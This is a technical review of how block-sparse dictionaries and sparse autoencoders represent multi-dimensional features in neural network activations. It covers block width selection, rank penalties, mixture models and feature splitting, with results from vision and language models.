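Gurnee and colleagues could test the six-dimensional character-count subspace because they knew which variable to look for, but a dictionary has to reserve directions for thousands of unlabelled features. Block dictionaries reserve several directions at a time. Most give every block the same width, even though features differ in how many directions they span. Researchers have proposed several ways to adapt the width to the data, but most of the evidence on these methods comes from synthetic data and vision models.

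### How a block dictionary works

Suppose a dictionary has G blocks of width b. For each block j, the encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix Eⱼ and adds a constant vector cⱼ, which gives b coordinates:

zⱼ = Eⱼx + cⱼ.

The dictionary ranks the blocks by the norm ‖zⱼ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the contributions of the selected blocks:

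x̂ = Σ Dⱼzⱼ, summed over the k selected blocks.

The b columns of Dⱼ are the block's atoms. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction error.

Unlike the coefficients of a standard SAE, a block's coordinates can be negative. A block of six perpendicular atoms can therefore reach all of the space they span, while non-negative coefficients would limit the same atoms to 1/64 of it. The block's norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and its coordinates represent the feature's value. On the three-harmonic curve, a block of six perpendicular unit atoms would have a norm of 1 at every angle, while its coordinates would trace the curve.

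Selection by norm ignores the choice of axes within a block. If Q is a rotation matrix, then

(DⱼQᵀ)(Qzⱼ) = Dⱼzⱼ,

so rotating the atoms and the coordinates together leaves the contribution unchanged. A rotation also preserves length, so the norm stays the same and the dictionary selects the same blocks. The penalty in a standard SAE does not have this property. A point with coordinates (1, 0) costs 1, but the same point costs 1.41 if the axes turn by 45 degrees. A block therefore learns a subspace, and its individual axes have no meaning of their own. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to its contributions and use the principal components as axes.

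The paper calls these dictionaries block-sparse featurizers and compares three versions. The vanilla version learns the encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version requires the atoms in each block to be perpendicular unit vectors, and its encoder is the transposed decoder multiplied by one learned scale factor. The Group Lasso version has no fixed k. It multiplies each zⱼ by max(1 − θⱼ/‖zⱼ‖, 0), where θⱼ is a learned threshold, so blocks with norms below their thresholds become zero and the others shrink.

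How to measure the occupied dimension depends on the version. In the vanilla version, training can stretch a coordinate in the encoder and shrink the matching atom in the decoder. This changes the norm and any rank statistic of the coordinates, but not the contribution Dⱼzⱼ. The Grassmannian version prevents this rescaling. For the other two, computing the rank from the contributions is safer.

Fel and colleagues tested all three on synthetic data with 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved manifolds, with four features active at a time. With the best settings from a sweep, the block that best matched a feature explained on average 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in that feature's contribution, against 53 per cent for a standard SAE. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used similar synthetic data and obtained 77 per cent with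 a Grassmannian dictionary of 256 blocks of width 3, against 36 per cent for an SAE with as many parameters. Blocks were clearly better in both studies, but 77 per cent is well short of near-perfect recovery, even though every feature in the second study would have fitted into a single block.

### Giving every block spare width

Reconstruction error cannot determine the right block width, because a wider block can always account for a little more of the activation. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on the vision model DINOv3, reconstruction improved with every increase in the block width b. One alternative is to make all the blocks wider than necessary and then measure how many dimensions each one occupies.

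Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries with block widths from 1 to 32 on DINOv3's final layer, and measured the variance of each block's coordinates over the inputs that activated it. As the width rose to 16, the mean stable rank (total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction) settled near 3. They conclude that features in DINOv3 are on average roughly three-dimensional.

The entropy-based effective rank is very different for the same dictionaries. At width 16, it was 60 to 66 per cent of the width, or about 10 dimensions, in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, and 17 per cent, or about 3, in the Group Lasso version. A stable rank of 3 is compatible with an effective rank of 10 because stable rank depends only on the share of variance in a block's strongest direction. If that share is a third, the stable rank is 3, and spreading the rest evenly over the other 15 directions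 would give an effective rank of 11.5.

The typical vanilla or Grassmannian block of width 16 therefore has a few strong directions and many weaker ones. The rank statistics cannot show whether the weaker directions belong to the feature or contain traces of other features. Training does not penalise these blocks for using a spare direction that reduces the error. The Group Lasso version penalises large norms, and Fel and colleagues attribute its lower rank to this shrinkage. The number of dimensions a block occupies thus depends on the training method as well as the model.

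The most detailed measurement of a single block comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. Earlier studies had found neurons and SAE atoms that each respond to curved lines in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found one Grassmannian block of width 16 that was active at every orientation. They showed the network synthetic curves turned through 360 degrees and split the block's contribution into harmonics of the angle. The first four harmonics accounted for 59, 18, 12 and 7 per cent of the variance.

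A decomposition into harmonics can describe any closed curve, including one distorted by noise, so the higher harmonics could have come from noise. To test this, Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics each held only about 0.04 per cent of the variance in the output. The values measured with the original input were more than 300 times higher, so these harmonics reflect real structure in the network.

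The block also weakened the higher harmonics, so its output was closer to a plain circle than the network's raw response to the curves, in which the first four harmonics held 44, 26, 17 and 7 per cent of the variance. A dimension estimate based on the block's output will therefore tend to be too low.

This example also shows why a stable rank near 3 does not justify a width of 3. If each harmonic's variance divides equally between two directions, the strongest direction in the curve block holds 29 per cent of the variance, so the stable rank is 3.4. But it takes eight directions to capture 96 per cent of the variance.

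### Choosing the width with the shortest description

A wider block reduces the error but needs more numbers to describe each activation. The minimum description length principle puts both costs in bits and prefers the dictionary with the smallest total. Fel and colleagues add four parts:

total bits per activation = support + code + residual + dictionary/N.

Specifying the support, which is the set of k active blocks out of G, takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose them. More bits encode the code, which holds the active blocks' coordinates, and the residual, which is whatever the blocks leave unexplained. The bits that encode the dictionary's atoms are shared among the N activations it describes.

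The number of bits needed for the code and the residual depends on the distortion δ, which is the error that the analyst will accept. A direction with variance v takes ½log₂(v/δ) bits if v is larger than δ and none if it is smaller. The bits for the code include each block's directions only when the block is active. Fel and colleagues chose δ by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and testing them on three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly fell until the rounded activations explained less than about 80 per cent of the original variance, but depth estimation needed about 90 per cent.

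Blocks have a large advantage in the support cost when features are multi-dimensional. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary on the language model GPT-2 with 4,096 blocks of width 6, of which 20 are active on each token. They compared it with SAEs of 24,576 atoms, of which about 120 are active. Both dictionaries contain the same number of atoms and use 120 coefficients per token, but the cost of listing the active parts differs greatly:

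| Active parts | Number of choices | Support cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 4,096 blocks | 4,096 choose 20 | about 179 bits |
| 120 of 24,576 atoms | 24,576 choose 120 | about 1,089 bits |

The saving of 910 bits applies only if an SAE needs six atoms for every feature. If all 20 active features were single directions, an SAE could describe them with 20 atoms and would need 231 bits to specify which atoms are active. It would also need 20 coefficients instead of 120, so it would probably give the shorter description. The formula also assigns equal probability to all sets of atoms, but atoms that represent the same feature tend to be active together. A code that used this pattern would need fewer bits to specify the SAE's active atoms.

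In the DINOv3 experiments, Fel and colleagues varied the block width but fixed the number of blocks and the number of active blocks, so specifying which blocks were active took the same number of bits at every width. The best width is the one that gives the shortest description. Beyond it, another dimension would add more bits to the code and the dictionary than it would save in the residual. At the 20 per cent distortion level, the best width was 2 to 4 for the Grassmannian version and 1 to 3 for the vanilla version, and it fell as the number of blocks increased. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and their grid of widths coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular width.

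The distortion works much like a cut-off for principal components. If the three-harmonic curve were the only feature and always active, a distortion of 0.03 per direction would favour all six dimensions. A distortion of 0.07 would favour four, because the third harmonic's variance of 0.05 per direction would be below the distortion, and a distortion of 0.2 would favour two. For a language model, the analyst would have to set the distortion using a suitable task, such as predicting the next token.

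This method picks one width for the entire dictionary, which is a compromise between single directions and features that span six or more. The same calculation could in principle set a width for each block. In a space of 768 dimensions, widening one block from 2 to 3 adds 763 free parameters. The formula adds ½log₂N bits for each parameter, or about 14 bits if N is 300 million activations, so the extra dimension adds about 10,700 bits. If it saves a net one bit each time the block is active, after counting the bits for the additional coordinate, the block must be active at least 10,700 times to justify it. A feature recorded 100 times would almost never qualify for an extra dimension.

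### Penalising rank during training

A third approach starts with wide blocks and penalises each direction they use. Dalili and Mahdavi do this in the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), which selects blocks by norm in the same way as the vanilla version. For each block, the product Wⱼ = DⱼEⱼ is the matrix that turns an activation into the block's contribution. SASA adds a penalty to the average reconstruction error:

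λ × (‖W₁‖\* + ‖W₂‖\* + … + ‖W_G‖\*).

The nuclear norm ‖W‖\* is the sum of the singular values of W. Each singular value measures how much the matrix scales one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. A block that reproduces a four-dimensional subspace perfectly has four singular values of 1 and a nuclear norm of 4. Gradient descent cannot minimise the rank directly because the rank changes in jumps, but the nuclear norm changes continuously, and penalising it can push weak singular values to zero. The nuclear norm equals the smallest value of ½(‖D‖² + ‖E‖²) among all pairs of matrices D and E whose product is W, where ‖D‖² and ‖E‖² are the sums of the squared entries. Ordinary weight decay on the encoder and decoder therefore has a similar effect.

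A simple case shows how the penalty sets a dimension. Suppose a block contains one feature and nothing else, and let v be the feature's average squared size along one direction, taken over all tokens. If the block transmits this direction with strength s, the direction adds

v(1 − s)² + λs

to the objective. The minimum is at s = 1 − λ/(2v), or at s = 0 if v is less than λ/2. The penalty thus removes all directions with v below λ/2 and weakens the rest.

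If the three-harmonic curve were active on every token, λ = 0.15 would remove the third harmonic, shrink the second to a quarter of its size and shrink the first to 79 per cent. The remaining rank of 4 would be a reasonable estimate of the number of strong directions, but the block's output would be close to a circle. Retraining at width 4 without the penalty could restore the relative sizes of the first two harmonics.

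Averaging over all tokens creates a second problem, because it makes v small for rare features. A penalty might remove only the directions that hold less than 1 per cent of the variance of a feature active on one token in 100. For an equally strong feature active on one token in 10,000, the same threshold would be 100 per cent of the variance, so the penalty would remove the whole feature. A single λ therefore gives rare features lower ranks than common ones of the same shape. Weighting each block's penalty by how often the block is active would correct this.

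Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA recovers a feature exactly in an idealised case. They assume that the data contain a single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, that the blocks are wide enough, that only one block is active at a time and that λ is small. Every best solution then uses one block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof does not cover activations with several features at once.

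They tested the penalty on synthetic data with several features active at once. Each activation was the sum of eight of 128 features, whose subspaces had between one and eight dimensions. The dictionary had 128 blocks of width 10. They defined effective rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up at least 90 per cent of the sum of all the squared singular values.

| Setting | Effective rank, one-dimensional features | Effective rank, eight-dimensional features | Variance explained |
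|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3 per cent |
| With penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2 per cent |

Without the penalty, the rank barely distinguishes a single direction from an eight-dimensional feature, which is direct evidence against reading the dimension from wide blocks after ordinary training. The penalty separates the two groups much better, but one-dimensional features still get a rank of four. Dalili and Mahdavi say that the penalty adapts each block to the dimension of its data, but their results support using it only to rank features by dimension, not to measure a feature's dimension. The averages include only blocks that captured at least half of their matched feature's subspace.

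### Steering tests on Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi's steering tests used a language model, unlike the rank test. They trained SASA with 4,096 blocks of width 8 on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They then selected the blocks whose norms best distinguished month and weekday names from other tokens.

The first test used prompts that gave a sentence ending in a month or weekday, such as one saying that a class meets on Monday, then repeated it without the final word. At the first mention of the name, the test removed the part of the model's activation that lay in the block's eight-dimensional subspace. It then measured the total probability of all month or weekday names at the end of the prompt. The second test replaced the name with an unrelated noun and added the block's average contribution for months or weekdays, multiplied by 2.

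| Test | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 86.1 per cent | 90.0 per cent |
| After removing the selected subspace | 40.9 per cent | 45.2 per cent |
| After removing a random subspace | 86.1 per cent | 90.0 per cent |
| Before addition | 5.6 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| After adding the selected block's vector | 78.7 per cent | 80.1 per cent |
| After adding a random vector of equal length | 5.9 per cent | 5.9 per cent |

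Other blocks had little effect. Removing the next-best month block left the probability of month names at 85.9 per cent. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed component also changed almost nothing, so the size of the change to the activation cannot explain the result. Adding the weekday vector raised the probability of weekday names from 0.1 to 43.4 per cent even in prompts that called for a month.

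These tests show that the blocks contain information about months and weekdays that the model uses, but not that eight is the right width. The addition test used one fixed vector per concept, which a single atom could also represent. The removal test removed all eight dimensions together, and the remaining probability of 40 to 45 per cent suggests that some of the information lies elsewhere. Removing the block's principal components one at a time would show how many affect the prediction. Measuring the probability of the correct month, instead of all months together, would show whether the weaker components help distinguish neighbouring months.

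### Mixing block sizes

If features have different dimensions, a dictionary could contain blocks of different widths, and training might place each feature in a block that fits. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this on their synthetic data with 128 blocks of width 1, 38 of width 2 and 90 of width 3. They calculated that an ideal assignment of features to blocks would give a lower loss than their standard dictionary, but none of the four selection rules they tried produced that assignment.

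The first rule selected blocks by norm, as is usual. If a narrow block and a wide block contain the same direction, the wide block's norm is always at least as large, because its additional coordinates can only add to the sum of squares. Most straight-line features therefore ended up in blocks of width 3, and the recovery of curved features fell sharply.

The second rule divided each norm by the square root of the block's width, to compensate for the number of coordinates. This favoured the narrow blocks instead. If a contribution has length 1 in a three-dimensional subspace, a block of width 3 that contains the subspace scores 1/√3, or about 0.58. With three blocks of width 1 along perpendicular axes of the same subspace, the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3 and its block scores at least 1/√3. The wide block can therefore never score higher than all three narrow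 ones, even though it is the only block that can represent the whole feature by itself.

The third rule subtracted λb from the norm, a fixed penalty of λ per dimension. The theory of Fel and colleagues gives some support for a penalty of this form. They derive block selection from a statistical model in which each block is usually off and, when on, has coordinates distributed uniformly in a ball. The penalty for switching a block on then increases with the logarithm of the ball's volume, and for a large ball this logarithm grows roughly in proportion to b. But Fel and colleagues compare their penalty with the reduction in squared error, while Jerpelea and Ananthram subtracted theirs from the norm.

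No value of the width penalty λ could have selected the right width at every point of a curved feature. When the feature's value lies along one axis, a block of width 1 on that axis has the same norm as a block of width 3, so any penalty on width favors the narrow block. When the value lies between the axes, the wide block's norm can be up to 1.73 times the narrow block's. The rule selects a width for each activation separately, but the right width depends on all the values the feature takes.

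The fourth rule replaced the fixed number of active blocks with learned thresholds, as in JumpReLU autoencoders, and a penalty on the number of active blocks. It failed too, which suggests that competition between blocks for a fixed number of active slots is not the only cause of failure.

Jerpelea and Ananthram attribute all four failures to the way training begins. A feature becomes attached to a block in the first few passes through the data. Gradient descent does not then move it to a better block, because the move would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. This explanation is consistent with the lower loss they calculated for the ideal assignment, but they did not test it by starting training from that assignment. The early attachment would be the main obstacle if training kept the ideal assignment, whereas the selection rule would be the cause if features drifted away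 from it.

### Local subspaces from a mixture model

Another method divides activation space into regions and fits a separate subspace in each. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply a classical statistical model of this kind, the mixture of factor analyzers, to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The model describes an activation in region r as

x = μᵣ + Wᵣz + noise,

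where μᵣ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wᵣ span its local subspace and z contains the coordinates within that subspace. To decompose a new activation, the method calculates the probability that it came from each region. This usually gives a centre plus a displacement from it.

The published mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions were trained on 100 million activations. Every region had a subspace of rank 10, a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping training manageable. These models therefore do not estimate a dimension for each region. In principle, an analyst could estimate one by fitting several ranks and comparing how well each predicts new activations from the region.

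A region also does not correspond to a feature. Some regions cover a broad topic such as films, while others cover a single word, such as "National", in different contexts. Large concepts extend over several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A curved manifold would appear in this model as a chain of flat patches, each with fewer directions than the whole manifold spans.

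The deeper problem is that a mixture assumes each activation comes from only one region, while in the additive picture an activation is a sum of points from several feature manifolds. When the region is uncertain, the mixture gives several regions probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about which region produced the activation and do not mean that several features are present. Averaging a weekday vector and a vector for French text would yield half of each, while the activation contains both in full.

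A mixture can still describe sums by using a separate region for each combination of features, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In the synthetic data of Fel and colleagues, four of 128 features are active at a time, which allows about 10.7 million combinations. The local subspace for each combination would also have to cover the directions of all four features, so its rank would measure their total dimension and, like an estimate for a whole layer, would not give the dimension of each feature.

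On these synthetic data, the mixture recovered 38 per cent of the variance in individual features' contributions. Fel and colleagues then kept the subspaces it had learned, but selected several for each activation and added their contributions. This raised the figure to 88 per cent. The mixture had therefore found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way. They describe the change as a heuristic because it abandons the assumption under which the model was trained.

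The additive assumption may not suit language models either, and Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that block dictionaries are a poor match for language. Mixtures have done well on some practical tasks. In a benchmark that tests whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, Shafran and colleagues used a mixture to change the continent in Gemma-2-2B with 85.7 per cent accuracy, against 71.7 per cent with an SAE. The region centres alone achieved 86 per cent, so the local subspaces added nothing. The local subspaces did help on a multiple-choice task, where using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent.

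Steering results help little in choosing a rank. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) steered four language models towards six concepts, including animals, countries and weekdays, with points sampled from subspaces of rank 1 to 16. They scored the text from 0 to 2, with higher scores for text that was fluent, followed the instruction, mentioned the concept and covered many of its members. For subspaces centred on the concept's average activation, scores were mostly stable across ranks. In Gemma-3-1B, a classifier with a penalty on its rank scored 1.56 and one without the penalty scored 1.54.

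The position of the centre mattered more than the rank. In the same model, sampling in all directions around the average activation, without any subspace, scored 1.39, almost the same as the 1.40 for mixtures of factor analyzers. This baseline did much worse in the other three models, so the subspace contributes something. But a rank-1 subspace through the right centre can score well without reproducing the shape of a feature, so a good steering score is weak evidence that a block is wide enough.

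### An estimate-then-resize procedure

These methods suggest first training a dictionary with spare width, then estimating each feature's dimension and resizing its block. None of the studies above did all of this, but several tested parts of it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Train a dictionary with blocks wider than most features need | Tested on synthetic data, vision models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B |
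| 2. Collect each block's contributions on the tokens where it is active | Tested on vision and language models |
| 3. Check that the block contains a single feature | Not tested systematically on blocks |
| 4. Estimate how many directions the feature spans | Tested with rank statistics, which were far too high for one-dimensional synthetic features |
| 5. Cut each block to the estimated width | Not tested |
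| 6. Retrain the dictionary, keeping each feature in its block | Not tested; training mixed widths from the start failed |
| 7. Compare the new dictionary with the old one on description length, reconstruction and the model's outputs | Each measure tested, but not on resized dictionaries |

Comparing a block's rank with a neighbour-based estimate of its intrinsic dimension would help in step 3. If the rank is 6 and the intrinsic dimension is 1 or 2, the block probably contains a curve or surface that bends through six directions, and the analyst should keep all six. If both numbers are near 6, the block may contain a six-dimensional feature or several simpler ones that vary independently. The comparison would miss unrelated features that are never active together, because their points would form separate low-dimensional pieces, so the analyst would also have to inspect the text on which the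 block is active.

For step 4, the null test on the InceptionV1 curve block gives a better cut-off than a fixed percentage of variance. The analyst could replace the weaker part of a block's input with noise of equal variance and keep only the directions in which the real data vary more than the noise. Evenly spread noise would not resemble interference from other features, so a stricter version would instead use activations from tokens where the feature is absent.

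Steps 5 and 6 could avoid the problem that made mixed block sizes fail, because each feature would already have its own block when the widths changed. Selecting the k largest norms would still favour wide blocks, but a separate threshold for each block, like those in the Group Lasso version, would remove the direct competition. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried thresholds, but their result does not show whether this would work, because they started training from a random state in which features were not yet matched to suitable blocks.

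## What happens when a feature gets too few dimensions

A dictionary gives a feature too few dimensions when it describes each point of the feature with fewer coefficients than the feature's span dimension. No fixed group of atoms that small can reproduce the whole feature, so the dictionary has to split the feature, using different atoms for different values. Splitting affects standard SAEs most, but it also occurs with narrow blocks and with some blocks wide enough to represent the whole feature.

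### The number of atoms a split feature needs

Suppose a feature has length t and span dimension d, and the dictionary may use at most k atoms at a time for it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for every k below d, the number of atoms N needed to reconstruct every point to within a distance ε satisfies

N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas on the sphere of radius t inside the feature's span. Any k atoms span a k-dimensional subspace, and the points within ε of it make up a share of the sphere that is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). N atoms form at most kNᵏ groups of k or fewer. These groups can cover the feature only if Nᵏ·(ε/t)^(d − k) exceeds some constant, and taking the kth root gives the bound. Once k reaches d, the problem disappears, because d atoms that span the subspace reproduce every point exactly.

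If k = 1, each atom covers only the points close to its own line, and the exponent is d − 1. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many atoms for a flat circle, but eight times as many for a feature that fills a sphere in four dimensions. Comparing areas exactly gives these minimum numbers:

| Span dimension | Exponent | Atoms for a 10 per cent error | Atoms for a 1 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
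| 2 | 1 | 16 | 158 |
| 4 | 3 | 2,350 | 2.35 million |

The table allows negative coefficients. An atom in a standard SAE covers only one end of its line, which roughly doubles the numbers.

Each atom must also be active during training to learn. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if every point activates one of N atoms, the feature must occur at least (N − 1)·log(19N) times for a 95 per cent chance of activating them all. This is 86 occurrences for 16 atoms but about 25,000 for 2,350, so a rare four-dimensional feature would not occur often enough to train the atoms it needs.

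The bound applies only to features that fill a patch of the sphere in their span, and many feature manifolds do not. A flat circle does, but a thin curve in six dimensions does not. On the three-harmonic curve, one atom covers a stretch at least 2ε long. Since the curve has length 9.73, 49 atoms are enough for an error of ε = 0.1, and the number grows in proportion to 1/ε rather than (1/ε)⁵. The number of atoms therefore depends on the feature's intrinsic dimension when it is finely split, and on its span dimension when it is represented as a whole.

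The bound also assumes a limit of k atoms per feature, whereas SAEs limit or penalise the total number of active atoms for each token and can use more for one feature than for another. Dalili and Mahdavi varied this total on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features with up to 16 dimensions. With 64 active atoms, a TopK SAE used about 32 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension, one for each sign. With 32 active atoms, it used 647 atoms for such a feature, and the share of the feature's variance that it explained fell from 93 to 47 per cent. Four-dimensional features took about 8 atoms in both cases, so a tight limit splits the features with the most dimensions first.

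### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra atoms

An SAE can split a feature even when it has enough active atoms to avoid splitting it. The standard training objective includes a sparsity term, an L1 penalty weighted by λ, that is smaller for a point when one atom points straight at it than when the point lies between atoms.

Suppose a ring has radius 1, λ is 0.1, and the dictionary has two atoms at right angles in the ring's plane. For the point on the ring halfway between them, the best coefficients are 0.607 each, because the penalty shrinks them by λ from the exact value of 0.707. The objective, half the squared error plus the penalty, is then 0.131. If the dictionary gains an atom that points directly at this point, the best coefficient is 0.9 and the objective falls by 28 per cent to 0.095, even though the new atom lies in the same plane and doesn't let the dictionary represent anything new.

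Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general version. An unused atom lowers the loss whenever its dot product with the reconstruction error exceeds λ. When all d atoms of a perpendicular basis are active, the penalty leaves an error of λ along each of them. An atom pointing midway between them has a dot product of λ√d with this error, so adding it lowers the loss when d is at least 2. They also show that a basis with spare duplicate atoms is not a stable solution, because turning one duplicate even slightly away from the other lowers the loss.

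On a ring, the benefit of adding more atoms shrinks quickly. When λ is small, the average penalty with n evenly spaced atoms is (n/π)·tan(π/n) times the lowest possible penalty. This ratio is 1.27 for 4 atoms, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 16, so going from 4 to 8 atoms removes 80 per cent of the excess penalty.

The theorem assumes that the feature is spread evenly over a full sphere and that every input gets its best possible coefficients, which a trained encoder may not find. It does not cover TopK autoencoders, whose objective lacks the penalty the theorem relies on. It also shows only that extra atoms would lower the loss, not that training ends with a split feature.

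### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a fixed group of atoms, no larger than the span dimension, reconstructs every point, and their coefficients act as coordinates. In shattering, nearly separate sets of atoms cover different regions, such as different weekdays. In dilution, the sets overlap substantially, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. They call shattering and dilution forms of tiling because each atom covers a patch of the manifold.

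Capture is provably possible if some group of atoms spans exactly the manifold's subspace and all atoms in the dictionary are close enough to perpendicular. For span dimension d, every pair of atoms must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2d − 1), which is 0.33 for a flat ring and 0.09 for the three-harmonic curve. A dictionary that already tiles a manifold with closely spaced atoms fails this condition. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search that permits negative coefficients, so it doesn't show that ordinary training leads to capture.

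To see which regime training produces, they built synthetic data from 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each manifold had the same average size and a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million such points and varied k, the number of active atoms, from 3 to 25. To measure capture, they kept only the few atoms that best matched a manifold's subspace and calculated how much of the manifold's variance those atoms reconstructed.

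When the number of active atoms, k, was small, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and each manifold was shattered, while at large k, redundant atoms fired at every point and diluted the manifolds. Capture reportedly peaked in between, near k = 4. This is surprisingly low, because four of these manifolds span about 10.5 dimensions on average, and a linear code needs about that many active atoms to reproduce them. Groups of atoms inferred from co-activation matched the true manifolds most clearly at k between 8 and 16, which fits the 10.5-dimension span better.

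Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. The variance explained levelled off only when they included many more atoms than the manifold's span dimension. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the decade and others that responded to one final digit, and so became active every ten years.

### Whether one manifold can absorb a growing dictionary

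Atoms used for one manifold are not available for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when this would stop larger SAEs from finding new features. They treat training as dividing N atoms among features. They assume that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1 + α) and that the loss on a feature with n atoms is proportional to n^−β. A few atoms remove most of the loss when β is large, but further atoms keep helping a little when it is small.

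If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the number grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)), so the share of atoms that find new features tends towards zero. A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and each of the others needed just one atom. With β far below α = 0.5, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features, and the other 97 per cent of its atoms went to the manifold.

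Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, because they know neither exponent. To estimate α, they looked at Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, in which how often an atom is active falls with its rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their own formula sets this slope equal to −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. The slopes are weak evidence either way, since splitting changes how often atoms are active. A more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

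To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on single synthetic manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with β around 0.05. That is below most estimates of α, so such a feature could take up most of a dictionary. When they varied the points' distance from the origin between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about 2d atoms, one for each direction along each axis. Features in language models also seem to vary in strength, which they consider the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice. They are unsure how ripples, such as the higher harmonics of a curve, would change the result.

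The encoder probably causes the plateau, because the L1 argument applies at any sufficiently large length. An encoder switches an atom on when a dot product passes a threshold. If all points have the same length, the threshold corresponds to a fixed angle, so the atom can respond to a narrow patch. If lengths vary fourfold, the atom responds to a narrow patch for weak activations and a wide one for strong activations, which makes fine tiling harder.

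If thousands of atoms shared a curve or surface, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity, and in the SAE they examined, those neighbours were never active. SAEs trained on the vision model InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates. The check is also less sensitive for manifolds with more dimensions. Among 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically about 20 degrees away, a similarity of only 0.94.

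Dalili and Mahdavi counted 77 atoms that respond selectively to month names in a Mistral 7B SAE with 65,536 atoms. That is enough to complicate an explanation of months, but it is only about 0.1 per cent of the dictionary.

### Partial labels and absorption

Analysts usually interpret an SAE one atom at a time, by reading the texts that activate it most. On a tiled manifold, each label describes one patch. Goodfire accurately labelled temperature atoms as cold weather and extreme heat, but these labels omit the temperature scale. Bhalla and colleagues warn that a single atom can also suggest a meaning the whole manifold does not have. An analyst who saw only an atom for years with the same final digit might miss that it belongs to a representation of time.

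A feature can have more atoms than dimensions without having been split. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped SAE atoms with similar directions and divided the number of atoms in each group by the number of principal components needed to explain 80 per cent of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. They interpret this as redundancy, but non-negative coefficients can require up to two atoms per dimension even without splitting.

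Absorption is a related fault, in which an atom for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because more specific atoms activate instead. An analyst who relied on an atom labelled "weekdays" might then wrongly conclude that a text mentions no weekdays. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes absorption from plain splitting, in which an atom for punctuation, for example, is replaced by separate atoms for commas, full stops and question marks, and no general atom remains.

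Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in GPT-2 for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals. They compared SASA, their block dictionary, with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the limit on active atoms to a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of atoms to reconstruct the activation. All had 24,576 atoms and about 120 active coefficients per token. In a separate test, they selected the units that best detected a family and used their coefficients to predict which member was present, such as which weekday.

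| Measure | Blocks of width 6 | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average family absorption | 23.9 per cent | 46.4 per cent (Matryoshka) |
| Member prediction from up to 6 coefficients | 86.2 per cent | 68.9 per cent (BatchTopK) |
| Member prediction from up to 24 coefficients | 94.8 per cent | 86.7 per cent (BatchTopK) |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2 per cent | 88.4 per cent (Matryoshka) |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7 per cent | 99.7 per cent (BatchTopK) |

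The blocks had about half the absorption and identified members much better, but they reconstructed the activations slightly worse. The written explanations of the blocks also predicted activity less accurately, perhaps because one sentence can't easily describe a unit that responds to several related things.

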